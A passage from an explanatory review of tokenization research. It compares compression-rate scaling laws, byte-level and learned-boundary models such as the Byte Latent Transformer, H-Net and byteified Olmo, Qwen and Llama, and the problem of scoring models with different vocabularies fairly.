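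Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 of these models with groups averaging 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes. The models had between 50 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and their training compute ranged from 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The researchers removed the original design's table of embeddings for short byte strings, because such a string can be longer than a group, which would make the compression rate less clear.

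They also trained 320 models with fixed vocabularies. Some used single characters (1.01 bytes per token), the Llama 3 tokenizer (4.57) or SuperBPE (6.16). Others used the Llama 3 tokenizer with 75% or 90% of its vocabulary disabled, which shortened the average token to 4.16 and 3.71 bytes while keeping the tables at full size.

For each run, the researchers chose the compute budget C, the network size N and the compression rate T in bytes per token. They then calculated the amount of training text B, in bytes, from the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × B / T. With one billion parameters, a budget of 10^20 FLOPs allows about 67 billion bytes of text at 4 bytes per token and 133 billion at 8. For each combination of budget and compression rate, the researchers found the best network size by fitting a parabola to the losses.

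### Splitting the savings between text and parameters

Their first scaling law describes how the best amount of text, B*, depends on the budget and the compression rate:

B* = B₀ × C^α × T^β

B₀, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. Rearranging the formula for computation gives N = C × T / (6 × B), and putting B* into it gives the best network size:

N* = C^(1−α) × T^(1−β) / (6 × B₀)

Dividing the first by the second gives the best number of bytes per parameter:

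B* / N* = 6 × B₀² × C^(2α−1) × T^(2β−1)

Whether developers should count data in tokens or bytes depends on the exponents. If β were 1, the best number of bytes per parameter would grow in proportion to T, so the best number of tokens per parameter would be constant, as the Chinchilla rule assumes. If β is 0.5, the exponent 2β − 1 is zero, so the best number of bytes per parameter doesn't depend on T. Similarly, if α is 0.5, the best ratio is the same at every budget.

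The fit gave α = 0.475 and β = 0.479 for the models that group bytes internally, and 0.501 and 0.446 for those with fixed vocabularies. All four are close to 0.5. The fitted formula for the first set of models implies that bytes per parameter fall by about a quarter over the 400-fold range of budgets, and by about a tenth between 1 and 12 bytes per token. If tokens were the right unit, the ratio would rise twelvefold over the second range.

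Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend about 60 bytes per parameter for English. With that ratio, the formula for computation gives the following designs at 10^20 FLOPs.

| Bytes per token | Best network size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 billion parameters | 32 billion bytes |
| 4 | 1.05 billion parameters | 63 billion bytes |
| 8 | 1.49 billion parameters | 89 billion bytes |

Doubling the compression rate halves the compute needed per byte, and the best use of the saved compute is to multiply both the amount of text and the number of parameters by about 1.4. A developer who adopts a more efficient tokenizer should therefore train a larger model, whereas Banerjee and colleagues propose the opposite for proteins.

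The evidence that the ratio is constant is stronger than the evidence for its exact value. Sixty bytes per parameter is only about 13 Llama 3 tokens, well below the 20 in the Chinchilla rule, and the SuperBPE team estimated 100 bytes.

*Byte Language Models* (October 2026) also casts some doubt on the constancy of bytes per parameter. Its best byte-level models used about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter as its best subword models at the same budget. But this isn't a clean test of the law, because the two families followed different recipes. For the first 30% of training, the byte-level models averaged the embeddings of four neighbouring bytes and predicted the next four together, which nearly doubled the text they read for the same number of training tokens. They also had extra embeddings for short byte strings. Here too, subword models reached a lower loss at equal training computation,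 while byte-level models did better at equal parameter count.

### The best length for a token

More compression isn't always better. The second scaling law gives the loss of the best model at each budget and compression rate, in bits per byte:

L* = L₀ × C^γ + F × ln²(C^δ × T / T₀) + E

The first term shrinks as the budget grows, since γ is negative. E is a floor that remains at any budget. The middle term is a penalty that is zero at the best compression rate, T = T₀ / C^δ, and grows as T moves above or below it. For the models that group bytes internally, the best rate is 3.69 bytes per token at 10^20 FLOPs and 3.33 at 2 × 10^21.

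The penalty depends on the logarithm of T, so it is the same for tokens half as long as the best length and tokens twice as long, about 0.015 bits per byte. The lowest losses the models reached also rise only slightly on either side of the best length.

| Bytes per token | 10^19 FLOPs | 10^20 FLOPs | 2 × 10^21 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.179 | 1.016 | 0.874 |
| 2 | 1.118 | 0.969 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 1.103 | 0.960 | 0.848 |
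| 6 | 1.110 | 0.963 | 0.854 |
| 8 | 1.127 | 0.975 | 0.865 |
| 12 | 1.160 | 0.999 | 0.884 |

At the largest budget, groups of 2 bytes did almost as well as groups of 4. To test whether the best length shifts, the researchers fitted three versions of the law to budgets up to 10^21 FLOPs and used them to predict the losses at 2 × 10^21. The typical error was 0.026 for a version that ignored compression, 0.012 for one with a fixed best length, and 0.009 for one with a shifting best length. This is clear evidence that the law should include compression and some, though weaker, evidence that the best length shifts.

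The models with fixed vocabularies showed a similar pattern. The complete Llama 3 tokenizer gave the lowest loss at budgets up to 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, but at 2 × 10^21 the version with 90% of its vocabulary disabled did better, at 0.8466 against 0.8479. That difference is tiny, and Limisiewicz and colleagues base their argument instead on the fitted δ, which implies a much faster shift toward short tokens for these models. Part of that shift may be an artefact, because the character-level models had 148,000 vocabulary entries, and scoring them took most of the computation in the smallest networks. That handicap shrinks as networks grow, which could look like a growing preference for short tokens.

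SuperBPE had a higher loss than ordinary byte-pair encoding at every budget, as expected if its 6.16 bytes per token exceeds the best token length.

The researchers suggest that shorter tokens suit larger budgets because the network runs more times over the same text, giving each byte more computation when the model is used. This trend conflicts with the scaling law that Tao and colleagues published in 2024, under which larger models should have larger vocabularies.

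The researchers also trained models that split text into fixed-length groups of bytes, regardless of content. At 10^20 FLOPs, their best loss was 0.973, compared with 0.960 for groups that follow the difficulty of the text and 1.016 for single bytes. Fixed-length groups therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from grouping. This may be the strongest single result for the view that tokenizers mainly save computation, though the remaining quarter of the gain depended on where the groups were split.

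### The cost of running the model

The compression rate that is best for training may not be best for a model that will answer millions of questions. The compute needed to run a model on one byte of text is roughly proportional to N / T, where N is the model's size and T is the token length in bytes, so longer tokens reduce compute for a model of a given size.

The result is different when models are compared at equal inference compute instead. Among models trained with 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, one with 3.3 billion parameters and 4 bytes per token and one with 6.7 billion parameters and 8 bytes per token both needed roughly 2.1 billion FLOPs per byte to run. They must therefore also have read about the same amount of text in training. The smaller model, which ran twice as often on the same text, scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, and the larger one scored 68.6%.

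This is a way of replacing parameters, but it works through more computation per parameter, not through knowledge in the tokens. On the easier half of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, however, models with 8 bytes per token did about as well as those with 4, and a 4.1-billion-parameter model with the longer tokens scored best. On the harder half, models with 4 bytes per token did better. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that easy tasks may not need the extra computation, and they advise longer tokens where running costs matter most.

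### What the experiments held fixed

All these models learned from text, and the main results come from plain English web pages. The researchers left out computer code to avoid mixing material of different density, and did not test speech, images or biological sequences. Shortening sequences can hurt performance. In a small protein experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, byte-pair encoding did worse than single residues, although the experiment did not use the saved computation to train on more data.

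The training recipe was also the same for every model from 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, with one learning rate and batches of 2 million bytes. Tuning it for each compression rate could change the best length. In Kocur's work on pair tables, an untuned learning rate had exaggerated the gain, and in the SuperBPE follow-up, the number of steps affected test scores more than the tokenizer did. None of the networks used a mixture of experts.

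Finally, both laws minimise bits per byte, and Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that even untrained models differ on this score. SuperBPE scored worse on it than byte-pair encoding but did better on most tasks, so the compression rate with the lowest loss may not give the most useful model.

### Languages that take more bytes

Bytes are only a rough measure of a text's content. Limisiewicz and colleagues compare languages by parity, the number of bytes a language needs relative to English for the same content, which they estimated from 1,000 translated sentences. A Russian translation takes about twice as many bytes as the English original, mainly because each Cyrillic letter takes two. The researchers then repeated the experiment at 10^20 FLOPs with separate models for five more languages and for a version of English with a meaningless byte added after each real one.

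| Language | Parity | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62 | 3.7 |
| French | 1.2 | 58 | 4.2 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 76 | 4.6 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96 | 5.7 |
| Padded English | 2.0 | 91 | 7.0 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 96 | 8.1 |

Languages with higher parity generally do best with longer tokens and more bytes per parameter. Padded English is the cleanest case because it has the same content as ordinary English. Its best token length nearly doubled, as expected if tokens should hold a certain amount of information rather than a certain number of bytes. But its best number of bytes per parameter rose by only 47%, so the rule of 60 can't be adapted to other languages by simple multiplication.

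When the researchers trained models on all six real languages together, giving each language text in proportion to its parity, the best ratio was around 70 bytes per parameter for every language. The best token lengths still differed, from 3.4 bytes for English to 6.3 for Hindi.

The multilingual tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM compress English and Arabic more than these targets, and Vietnamese and Hindi much less. Superword tokens could correct some of the under-compression. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) looked for a vocabulary size for each of ten randomly chosen languages that would give them all the same token count. No set of sizes came close with byte-pair encoding. SuperBPE could match the counts almost exactly, but only with a separate tokenizer for each language.

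A single model normally has one vocabulary for all its languages, and how well byte-pair encoding compresses each language depends on how much of it was in the corpus used to build the vocabulary. Developers can't easily adjust the compression for each language. Limisiewicz and colleagues see this as a strong argument for models that group bytes internally, which can use longer groups for Hindi than for English without changing a vocabulary.

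## The view that models should learn their own units

Some researchers want to drop the fixed vocabulary because they see it as a hand-designed aid that learned segmentation will make unnecessary. This objection is more general than the one about its uneven treatment of languages.

Supporters of this view often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but that general methods able to use more computation later overtook those systems. This happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. In computer vision, networks that learned from pixels replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

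In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), Hwang, Wang and Gu describe tokenization as "a pervasive handcrafted preprocessing step" and expect models without it to scale better. *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026), published by Cartesia, the voice-AI company where Gu also works, calls byte-level language models a test of whether general learning methods work at all. It questions researchers' right to tackle harder data if they can't learn language from bytes. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) describes a network that pools bytes into words and then into groups of words, and argues that byte-pair encoding and similar schemes leave the model stuck with their choice of units.

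Banerjee and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion for proteins, where they want expert knowledge built in from the start. Sutton's argument generalises from other fields, so it can't settle the question for tokens. Its supporters have to show that learned units beat byte-pair encoding at equal computation.

### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

Limisiewicz and colleagues based their scaling study on the Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). Its design starts from the fact that some bytes are much harder to predict than others. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the model has the M, the rest of "Mozart" is easy. An ordinary model runs its whole network once per token, whether that token is easy or hard to predict.

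To find the hard places, Pagnoni and colleagues first train a small byte-level model with 100 million parameters. At each position it assigns a probability p to each of the 256 possible next bytes, and its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If one byte has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy H is 0.47 bits. If all 256 bytes are equally likely, H is 8 bits. A new group starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin", H exceeds the threshold at the G and the first e. The G forms a group by itself, and the e starts a second group that runs to the end of the name, so the main network covers the whole name in two steps.

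The groups then pass through the encoder, main network and decoder that Limisiewicz and colleagues also used. To give the encoder more information, the original design also looks up embeddings for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at each position. It finds each string's row in the embedding table by taking a remainder, as over-encoding does, with 500,000 rows for each string length.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared three 8-billion-parameter models trained with the same amount of computation. One used the Llama 3 tokenizer, one started a new group of bytes after every space, and one used entropy to decide where each group began.

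| | Llama 3 tokenizer | Groups cut at spaces | Groups cut by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per unit | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 6 trillion bytes | 4.5 trillion bytes |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Average of seven tests | 60.0 | 58.0 | 61.1 |

The entropy model won four of the seven tests, but the researchers lowered its threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for testing, which improved the scores by using shorter groups and therefore more computation. The result is best read as a tie, which no earlier byte-level model had achieved at this size.

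The label "8 billion" also leaves out some parameters, as "400M" did for over-encoding. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts the tables for short byte strings and finds that the released Byte Latent Transformer labeled 1 billion has 4.53 billion parameters, and the one labeled 7 billion has 10.55 billion.

Pagnoni and colleagues then fixed the compute for running the model at 2.1 billion FLOPs per byte. Longer groups mean fewer steps, so this allows 3.9 billion parameters with the Llama 3 tokenizer, 5.2 billion with 6-byte groups and 6.6 billion with 8-byte groups. The tokenizer-based models did better with little training, but the grouped models overtook them at about one trillion bytes of text, 2.5 times the optimal amount for the baseline. By the usual approximation, reaching that point takes roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOPs of training. Limisiewicz and colleagues stopped at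 2 × 10^21, which may explain why 8-byte groups did worse in their comparison.

The clearest advantage of reading bytes was in spelling. On CUTE, a set of tests of a model's ability to spell, insert, delete or swap letters and words, the Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1% and the matching Llama 3 model scored 27.5%. Llama 3.1, which had trained on 16 times as much text, scored 20.0%, so more data alone did not produce the skill.

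### Boundaries trained with the rest of the network

The small model that sets these boundaries is not trained on whether they help the large one. Hwang and colleagues object that such a model is an external aid, much like a tokenizer, and their H-Net learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model.

Learning token boundaries is difficult because each boundary is a yes-or-no choice. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would change the loss. A tiny change usually doesn't change the choice, so it gives no signal about where the boundary should go. H-Net gets around this in several steps.

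1. An encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it.
2. The model compares the vector at position t with the one before it, after multiplying each by a learned matrix, and calculates p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity). Vectors that point the same way give p = 0, unrelated vectors give 0.5 and opposite ones give 1. A boundary goes wherever p is at least 0.5.
3. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network, which is an ordinary transformer.
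4. On the way back, the model blends each group's output with that of the group before it, using p as the weight. At p = 0.5 the decoder receives half of each, and at p = 1 it receives only the new group.
5. An extra term in the loss pushes the share of bytes that become boundaries toward a target, such as one in six.

The blending in the fourth step makes the loss depend smoothly on p, so training can adjust how certain each boundary is. When the researchers removed it, the average group length fluctuated widely during training and the predictions got much worse. Without the target in the fifth step, the model could keep nearly every byte, which saves almost nothing, or discard so many that it loses information.

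The main network can itself be an H-Net, so a two-stage model can group bytes into short pieces and then group those pieces into longer ones. Hwang and colleagues trained versions at two sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with the same bytes in every batch and almost the same computation per byte as a baseline transformer that used GPT-2's tokenizer. The baseline had 760 million parameters at the smaller size and 1.3 billion at the larger.

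| | Smaller: bits per byte | Smaller: average accuracy | Larger: bits per byte | Larger: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tokenizer | 0.756 | 53.3% | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| Single bytes, plain transformer | 0.859 | 44.1% | | |
| Fixed groups of 6 bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% | | |
| Groups cut at spaces | 0.755 | 53.4% | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| Learned groups, one stage | 0.755 | 53.6% | 0.728 | 56.2% |
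| Learned groups, two stages | 0.743 | 55.5% | 0.715 | 58.2% |

The two-stage H-Net was the best model at both sizes, and its smaller version matched the average accuracy of the larger baseline. This is a modest case of replacing parameters, because at equal computation the smaller H-Net has 870 million parameters and the larger baseline has 1.3 billion.

Less of this gain comes from learning the boundaries than the paper suggests. Hwang and colleagues describe the one-stage model as stronger than the model that cuts at spaces, but in the final scores the two tie at the smaller size, and the model that cuts at spaces is slightly ahead at the larger. The learned boundaries also fall mostly at spaces. Only the two-stage model had an advantage, and there was no two-stage model with rule-based boundaries to compare it with, so the gain could come partly from having two levels.

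Results on other data help to separate these explanations. In computer code, cutting at spaces again did as well as the two-stage model (0.3163 bits per byte against 0.3161), and both beat the Llama 3 tokenizer's 0.3376. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-stage model reached 0.703, against 0.740 for the Llama 3 tokenizer and 0.748 for cutting at spaces. It also answered 66.3% of a set of Chinese pronoun puzzles correctly, compared with 59.9% for the tokenizer-based model. Learning the boundaries seems to help where no good rule for them is known.

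Cartesia reports larger gains from a newer generation of H-Nets. One-stage models needed up to three to five times less training computation than comparable transformers with byte-pair encoding, which the company attributes entirely to learned tokenization. A two-stage model matched an open 3-billion-parameter transformer while using a tenth of the computation and data. The first comparison is more informative because Cartesia controlled both sides of it. The second, against another group's model, can also reflect differences in training text and recipe.

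### Learning boundaries by trial and error

H-Net also relies on the straight-through estimator, a shortcut in which the model predicts with a rounded value but calculates corrections as if the value had not been rounded. The corrections are therefore slightly wrong, although they often work in practice.

Dauncey and Wattenhofer propose an alternative in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They treat each boundary as an action that the model tries at random, and training makes that action more likely when the loss is low. This method, called a score-function estimator, gives the correct gradient on average.

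Suppose the loss on a passage is 2.0 if the model puts a boundary at a certain byte and 2.4 if it doesn't, and the model currently puts one there 30% of the time. Raising that probability changes the expected loss at a rate of 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the probability should go up. The model tries only one option at a time, so this rate has to be estimated. When it places a boundary, the estimate is the loss divided by the probability of that choice, 2.0 / 0.3 = 6.7. When it doesn't, the estimate is the negative of that ratio, −2.4 / 0.7 = −3.4. Over many tries the estimates average to −0.4, but they are noisy, and a single one can have the wrong sign.

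A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract a typical loss, say 2.3, before dividing. The two records become −1.0 and −0.14, which still average to −0.4 but vary far less. Designers of mixture-of-experts models use a straight-through shortcut instead, because choosing experts involves so many decisions per token that this method would be too noisy. Placing boundaries requires only one decision per byte, so the method is more practical here.

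### Learned units for DNA

DNA is the natural place to try learned boundaries because it has no spaces and biologists have not agreed on any other unit. On the human genome, H-Nets needed about 3.6 times less data than models that read single letters to reach the same loss, but they had about twice as many parameters.

In *DNAChunker*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) adapted the mechanism to models that fill in hidden letters. They argue that both common ways of shortening DNA, k-mers and byte-pair encoding, damage its meaning. In addition to the problem of shifting k-mer blocks, byte-pair encoding favours the most frequent strings, which in a genome are typically repeats with no function. Both methods also cut through known motifs, the short patterns to which proteins bind.

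Hiding letters creates a problem that H-Net doesn't have. If the model can merge a blank with its neighbours, it may learn to place boundaries based on where the blanks are, and real DNA has no blanks. Kim and colleagues therefore force a boundary on each side of every hidden letter. They also block the direct path from encoder to decoder at those positions, because the encoder reads in both directions and could otherwise send the decoder information that bypasses the main network.

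The resulting model has 172 million parameters and was trained only on the human reference genome. Across five sets of tests, from finding regulatory sites to predicting the effects of mutations, it matched or outperformed competing models, including some that were larger and trained on the genomes of many species. The learned groups tended to keep motifs whole and changed little when the researchers mutated the sequence. The method still uses some expert knowledge, because the training loss gives repetitive regions a tenth of the normal weight, which builds in the assumption that they matter less.

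### Converting a finished model to bytes

Despite these results, every leading language model still used subword tokens in October 2026, according to Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues in *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes* (*Nature*, 2026). They say this is because developers constantly improve the training data and recipes for subword models, and a byte-level model trained from scratch has to catch up with all of those improvements. They instead convert a finished subword model to operate on bytes, which they call byteification.

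The converted model keeps the original's main network and adds a boundary predictor and a small byte-level encoder and decoder. The researchers first freeze the main network and train the new parts to imitate the tokenizer and vocabulary tables those parts replace, then train everything together. The two phases use 9.8 billion and 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical pretraining run.

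The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net place boundaries using only the bytes so far, while a subword tokenizer also uses the bytes that follow. From "the flower" alone, a predictor can't determine whether the word ends there or continues as "flowers" or "flowerbed". It may detect the compound only at the b, and so produce the unit "flowerb". To imitate a tokenizer more closely, Minixhofer and colleagues gave their boundary predictor one more byte of input, which was enough to match over 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. During generation the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts each byte together with whether a unit ends there, which doubles its output vocabulary from 256 to 512.

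They converted Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion), and gave an unconverted copy of Olmo 3 the same extra training. Scores are percentages.

| | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with extra training | Olmo 3 in bytes | Qwen3 | Qwen3 in bytes | Llama 3 | Llama 3 in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 62.3 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 60.7 | 59.8 |
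| Spelling and letters | 54.3 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 78.9 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 35.8 | 30.4 |
| Code, one attempt | 31.1 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 29.1 | 23.7 |
| Code, best of 16 attempts | 49.7 | 47.8 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 69.0 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

On average, the converted models match the originals, but the averages include spelling tests, and the training text contained 75 million tokens of made-up spelling exercises. The extra training alone raised Olmo 3's spelling score by 16 points, and reading bytes added another seven. Most of the drop in mathematics scores also came from the extra training, not the conversion. The converted models did worse on code when given one attempt but better when given 16, which suggests that they write more varied answers.

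This suggests that subword tokens may be most useful early in training and dispensable later. The main network had learned almost entirely from subword tokens, and it kept working after the tokenizer was removed. The models in *Byte Language Models* fit this pattern, since they grouped bytes in fours only in the first part of training.

The new boundary predictor still copies the tokenizer's decisions, though, and in the 2025 version each byte also receives the embedding of the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger encoder could replace those embeddings. The conversion shows that a model can absorb its tokenizer, but it doesn't show that the model never needed one. A stronger test would remove the subword units at different points in training and compare the results.

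Byte-level models trained from scratch did much worse on the same tests. The best of three averaged 56.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer averaged 48.9%, though their data and training methods also differed.

Converted models can also use longer units than a vocabulary allows, because they have no output table to score. When Minixhofer and colleagues moved a 1-billion-parameter model to SuperBPE vocabularies, scoring that table began to dominate the computation somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries. When timed, however, the converted Olmo 3 was faster than the original only at about 6.6 bytes per unit, well above the usual 4.4. Counting FLOPs had made byte-level models look faster than they are, so the researchers recommend measuring speed directly.

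A subword model can also teach a smaller byte-level one through distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, not just the right one. Llama 3 produces 128,256 probabilities for each position, so developers usually store only the largest. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington instead convert them to probabilities for bytes, according to henry (2026), in *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. If the teacher gives "the" 50%, "to" 20% and "a" 30%, the first byte is t with 70% probability and a with 30%, and after a t, the next byte is h with 50/70, or 71%. A few hundred numbers per position then hold the full distribution. Extrapolating from fitted scaling laws, the researchers predict that byte-level students will eventually score four percentage points higher than token-level ones.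 The method still needs a subword teacher.

### Bytes are a vocabulary too

In a September 2025 Hugging Face post, *There is no such thing as a tokenizer-free lunch*, Catherine Arnett replies that none of these models has escaped tokenization. Byte-level and dynamic methods still divide text into discrete units from a fixed vocabulary that someone chose. For bytes, the choice is UTF-8, the standard that encodes each character as one to four bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues likewise write that it is "more correct to say that UTF-8 is the tokenizer".

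UTF-8 is less efficient for some scripts than others because its designers gave the shortest codes to the Latin alphabet. A window of 8,192 bytes, which H-Net used in training, holds about 8,192 letters of English, 4,096 of Russian or 2,730 of Hindi. Grouping bytes internally can shorten the sequence that the main network reads, but the encoder and decoder still process every byte. Minixhofer and colleagues concede that this inefficiency may persist in byte-level models and point to other small units, including some that Arnett helped to develop.

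Learned boundaries also carry biases. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they added an inductive bias by making H-Net cut where neighbouring vectors differ, and they also chose the target length and the number of stages. These choices constrain the model much less than a list of 128,000 strings, and the model can partly override them. For example, with a target of six bytes per group, the smaller one-stage H-Net settled at 4.8. In the Byte Latent Transformer, the boundaries depend on where a small model is uncertain about the next byte, and so on which languages were most common in its training data.

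Translation tests of the Byte Latent Transformer show both a benefit and a drawback of learned units. It did much better than the matching Llama 3 model at translating into English from languages with little training text, scoring 12.7 against 4.7 for Bengali and 7.4 against 1.7 for Georgian. It did worse at translating from English into several languages, scoring 7.7 against 10.5 for Thai and 23.7 against 28.4 for Vietnamese.

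## How to compare models that read different tokens

Supporters of the three views often agree on what an experiment found but disagree on what to count. Huang and colleagues' table of pairs and triples replaced more than half of a network's dense parameters, but their model was over 13 times larger in total parameters than the one it matched. In *Byte Language Models*, subword models did better at equal training computation, while byte-level models did better at equal parameter count. The same runs can therefore support both the view that tokenizers save computation and the view that models should learn their own units.

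The choice of horizontal axis can change the conclusion of a comparison. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) compares byte-level and byte-pair models trained at six computation budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. For ordinary next-token models, the two loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the amount of text read. When plotted against FLOPs, they came together only at larger budgets, because a byte-level model uses more computation on the same text. The first graph is more useful to a developer with limited text, and the second to one with limited computing power.

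The vertical axis is harder to get right, because it needs a score that treats different vocabularies alike.

### What an untrained model scores

Loss per token isn't comparable across vocabularies, because an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. That is 8 bits for 256 byte values and 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens.

Schaeffer and Koyejo apply the same test to bits per byte, the usual remedy. If the 50,000 tokens average 4.5 bytes each, the untrained model scores 15.6 / 4.5, or about 3.5 bits per byte, while the untrained byte-level model scores 8.

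The vocabulary explains the gap between the untrained models, which guess uniformly. The word "the" with a space in front takes four bytes, so the byte-level model gives it a probability of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If it is a single token, the other model gives it 1 in 50,000. A string such as "xqzj" probably needs four tokens, so the byte-level model gives it the higher probability, 1 in 4.3 billion against 1 in 6 × 10^18. Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in a corpus, so even a uniform guess over that vocabulary gives common strings a higher probability. If a tokenizer cuts text into blocks of k bytes, without learning from any corpus, the untrained score is exactly 8 bits per byte for every k.

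Schaeffer and Koyejo repeated the calculation with real byte-pair vocabularies of every size from 256 to about a million. On English web text, the untrained score was lowest with about 24,000 entries, at 3.24 bits per byte, and rose to 3.93 with a million. The best size was 504 entries for Hindi, about 8,000 for computer code and about 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still falling or flat at the end of the range.

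This head start can disappear in training. Before training, the released SuperBPE tokenizer with 200,000 entries scores 0.88 bits per byte better than the byte-pair tokenizer of the same size. After Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with the two tokenizers, SuperBPE was 0.002 worse. The untrained gap is a poor guide to the trained one, so subtracting 0.88 from a published result would be misleading. But the test does show that a bits-per-byte score measures the tokenizer and the network together, not the network alone.

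### Scoring a model against its own token frequencies

Another approach divides out what the vocabulary supplies. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, used the unigram-normalized loss, which compares the model with a very simple predictor that knows only how often each token occurs:

normalized loss = average over tokens of −log₂ (p / f)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and f is that token's frequency in the corpus. If a token makes up 1% of the corpus and the model gives it 50%, it contributes −log₂(0.5/0.01), or about −5.6 bits. Better models have more negative scores.

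Tao and colleagues wanted to fit a scaling law for the best vocabulary size, so they needed a score that didn't depend on vocabulary size. To support using the normalized loss, they reported that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which on any one text is bits per byte times a constant. They measured this on models of six sizes, from 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters, each trained with vocabularies of about 4,000 to 96,000 entries.

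Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published graph and coloured them by model size. Large models beat small ones on both measures, and that alone produces a nearly straight line. But the normalized loss is meant to compare vocabularies at a given model size. Within each size, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they subtracted each size's average from both measures, the overall correlation fell to 0.057.

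The two measures also pick different winners. At every model size, bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary trained, while the normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,000 and 48,000 entries. A short identity shows why:

normalized loss = (bytes per token) × (model's bits per byte − bits per byte from frequencies alone)

Suppose two models both score 0.9 bits per byte. One has 4-byte tokens, and its token frequencies alone would give 2.5 bits per byte. The other has 5-byte tokens, and its frequencies alone would give 2.2. Their normalized losses are 4 × (0.9 − 2.5) = −6.4 and 5 × (0.9 − 2.2) = −6.5. The second model looks better, although both need the same number of bits for the text. The normalized loss again depends on the number of tokens, which was the original problem with loss per token.

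### Three properties that no score can combine

Schaeffer and Koyejo then asked whether any score could be neutral, and proved that none can have all of these properties:

1. **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, a model that predicts the true distribution of texts gets a better average score than any other.
2. **Same predictions, same score.** If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however their tokenizers split it.
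3. **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

They call this the tokenizer trilemma. The proof starts with two lossless tokenizers, A and B, whose untrained models make different predictions.

1. Imagine a corpus whose true distribution is exactly what A's untrained model predicts.
2. Because A is lossless, some model that reads A's tokens could reproduce the predictions of B's untrained model. Call it the copy.
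3. By the first property, A's untrained model scores better than the copy, because it matches the truth and the copy doesn't.
4. By the second property, the copy gets the same score as B's untrained model.
5. So A's untrained model scores better than B's, and the third property fails.

Step 1 uses an unusual corpus, made by drawing tokens at random. The proof doesn't rule out the weaker requirement that untrained models tie only on English web text. Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that neutrality shouldn't depend on the corpus. Step 2 also assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which a network of fixed size can't. Bits per byte and the normalized loss remain flawed despite these limits of the proof, because the earlier examples show directly what each gives up.

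| Score | What it gives up | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | Untrained models tie | Which tokenizer and model together encode the text in fewer bits? |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | Same predictions, same score | How far has each model moved from its own tokenizer's starting point? |
| Unigram-normalized loss | Same predictions, same score | How much does each model improve, per token, on its own token frequencies? |

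The right choice depends on the claim. If the claim is that informed tokens can replace parameters, the head start should count, and bits per byte includes it. Subtracting the untrained score removes the head start, which makes sense when the claim is that a network learned more in training because of its tokens. But with that measure, a vocabulary that supplied a great deal of knowledge would look worse the more it supplied.

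### Bits per byte and test scores

Developers usually care about what a model can do, and hope that a lower loss indicates greater ability. The best data for checking this comes from *TokEval*, in which Meister (2026) trained a model of about 1.27 billion parameters with each of 46 tokenizers, keeping almost everything else the same. Of the tokenizers, 44 were new, built using five vocabulary-building algorithms, several rules for splitting text beforehand and several mixtures of English, other languages, mathematics and code.

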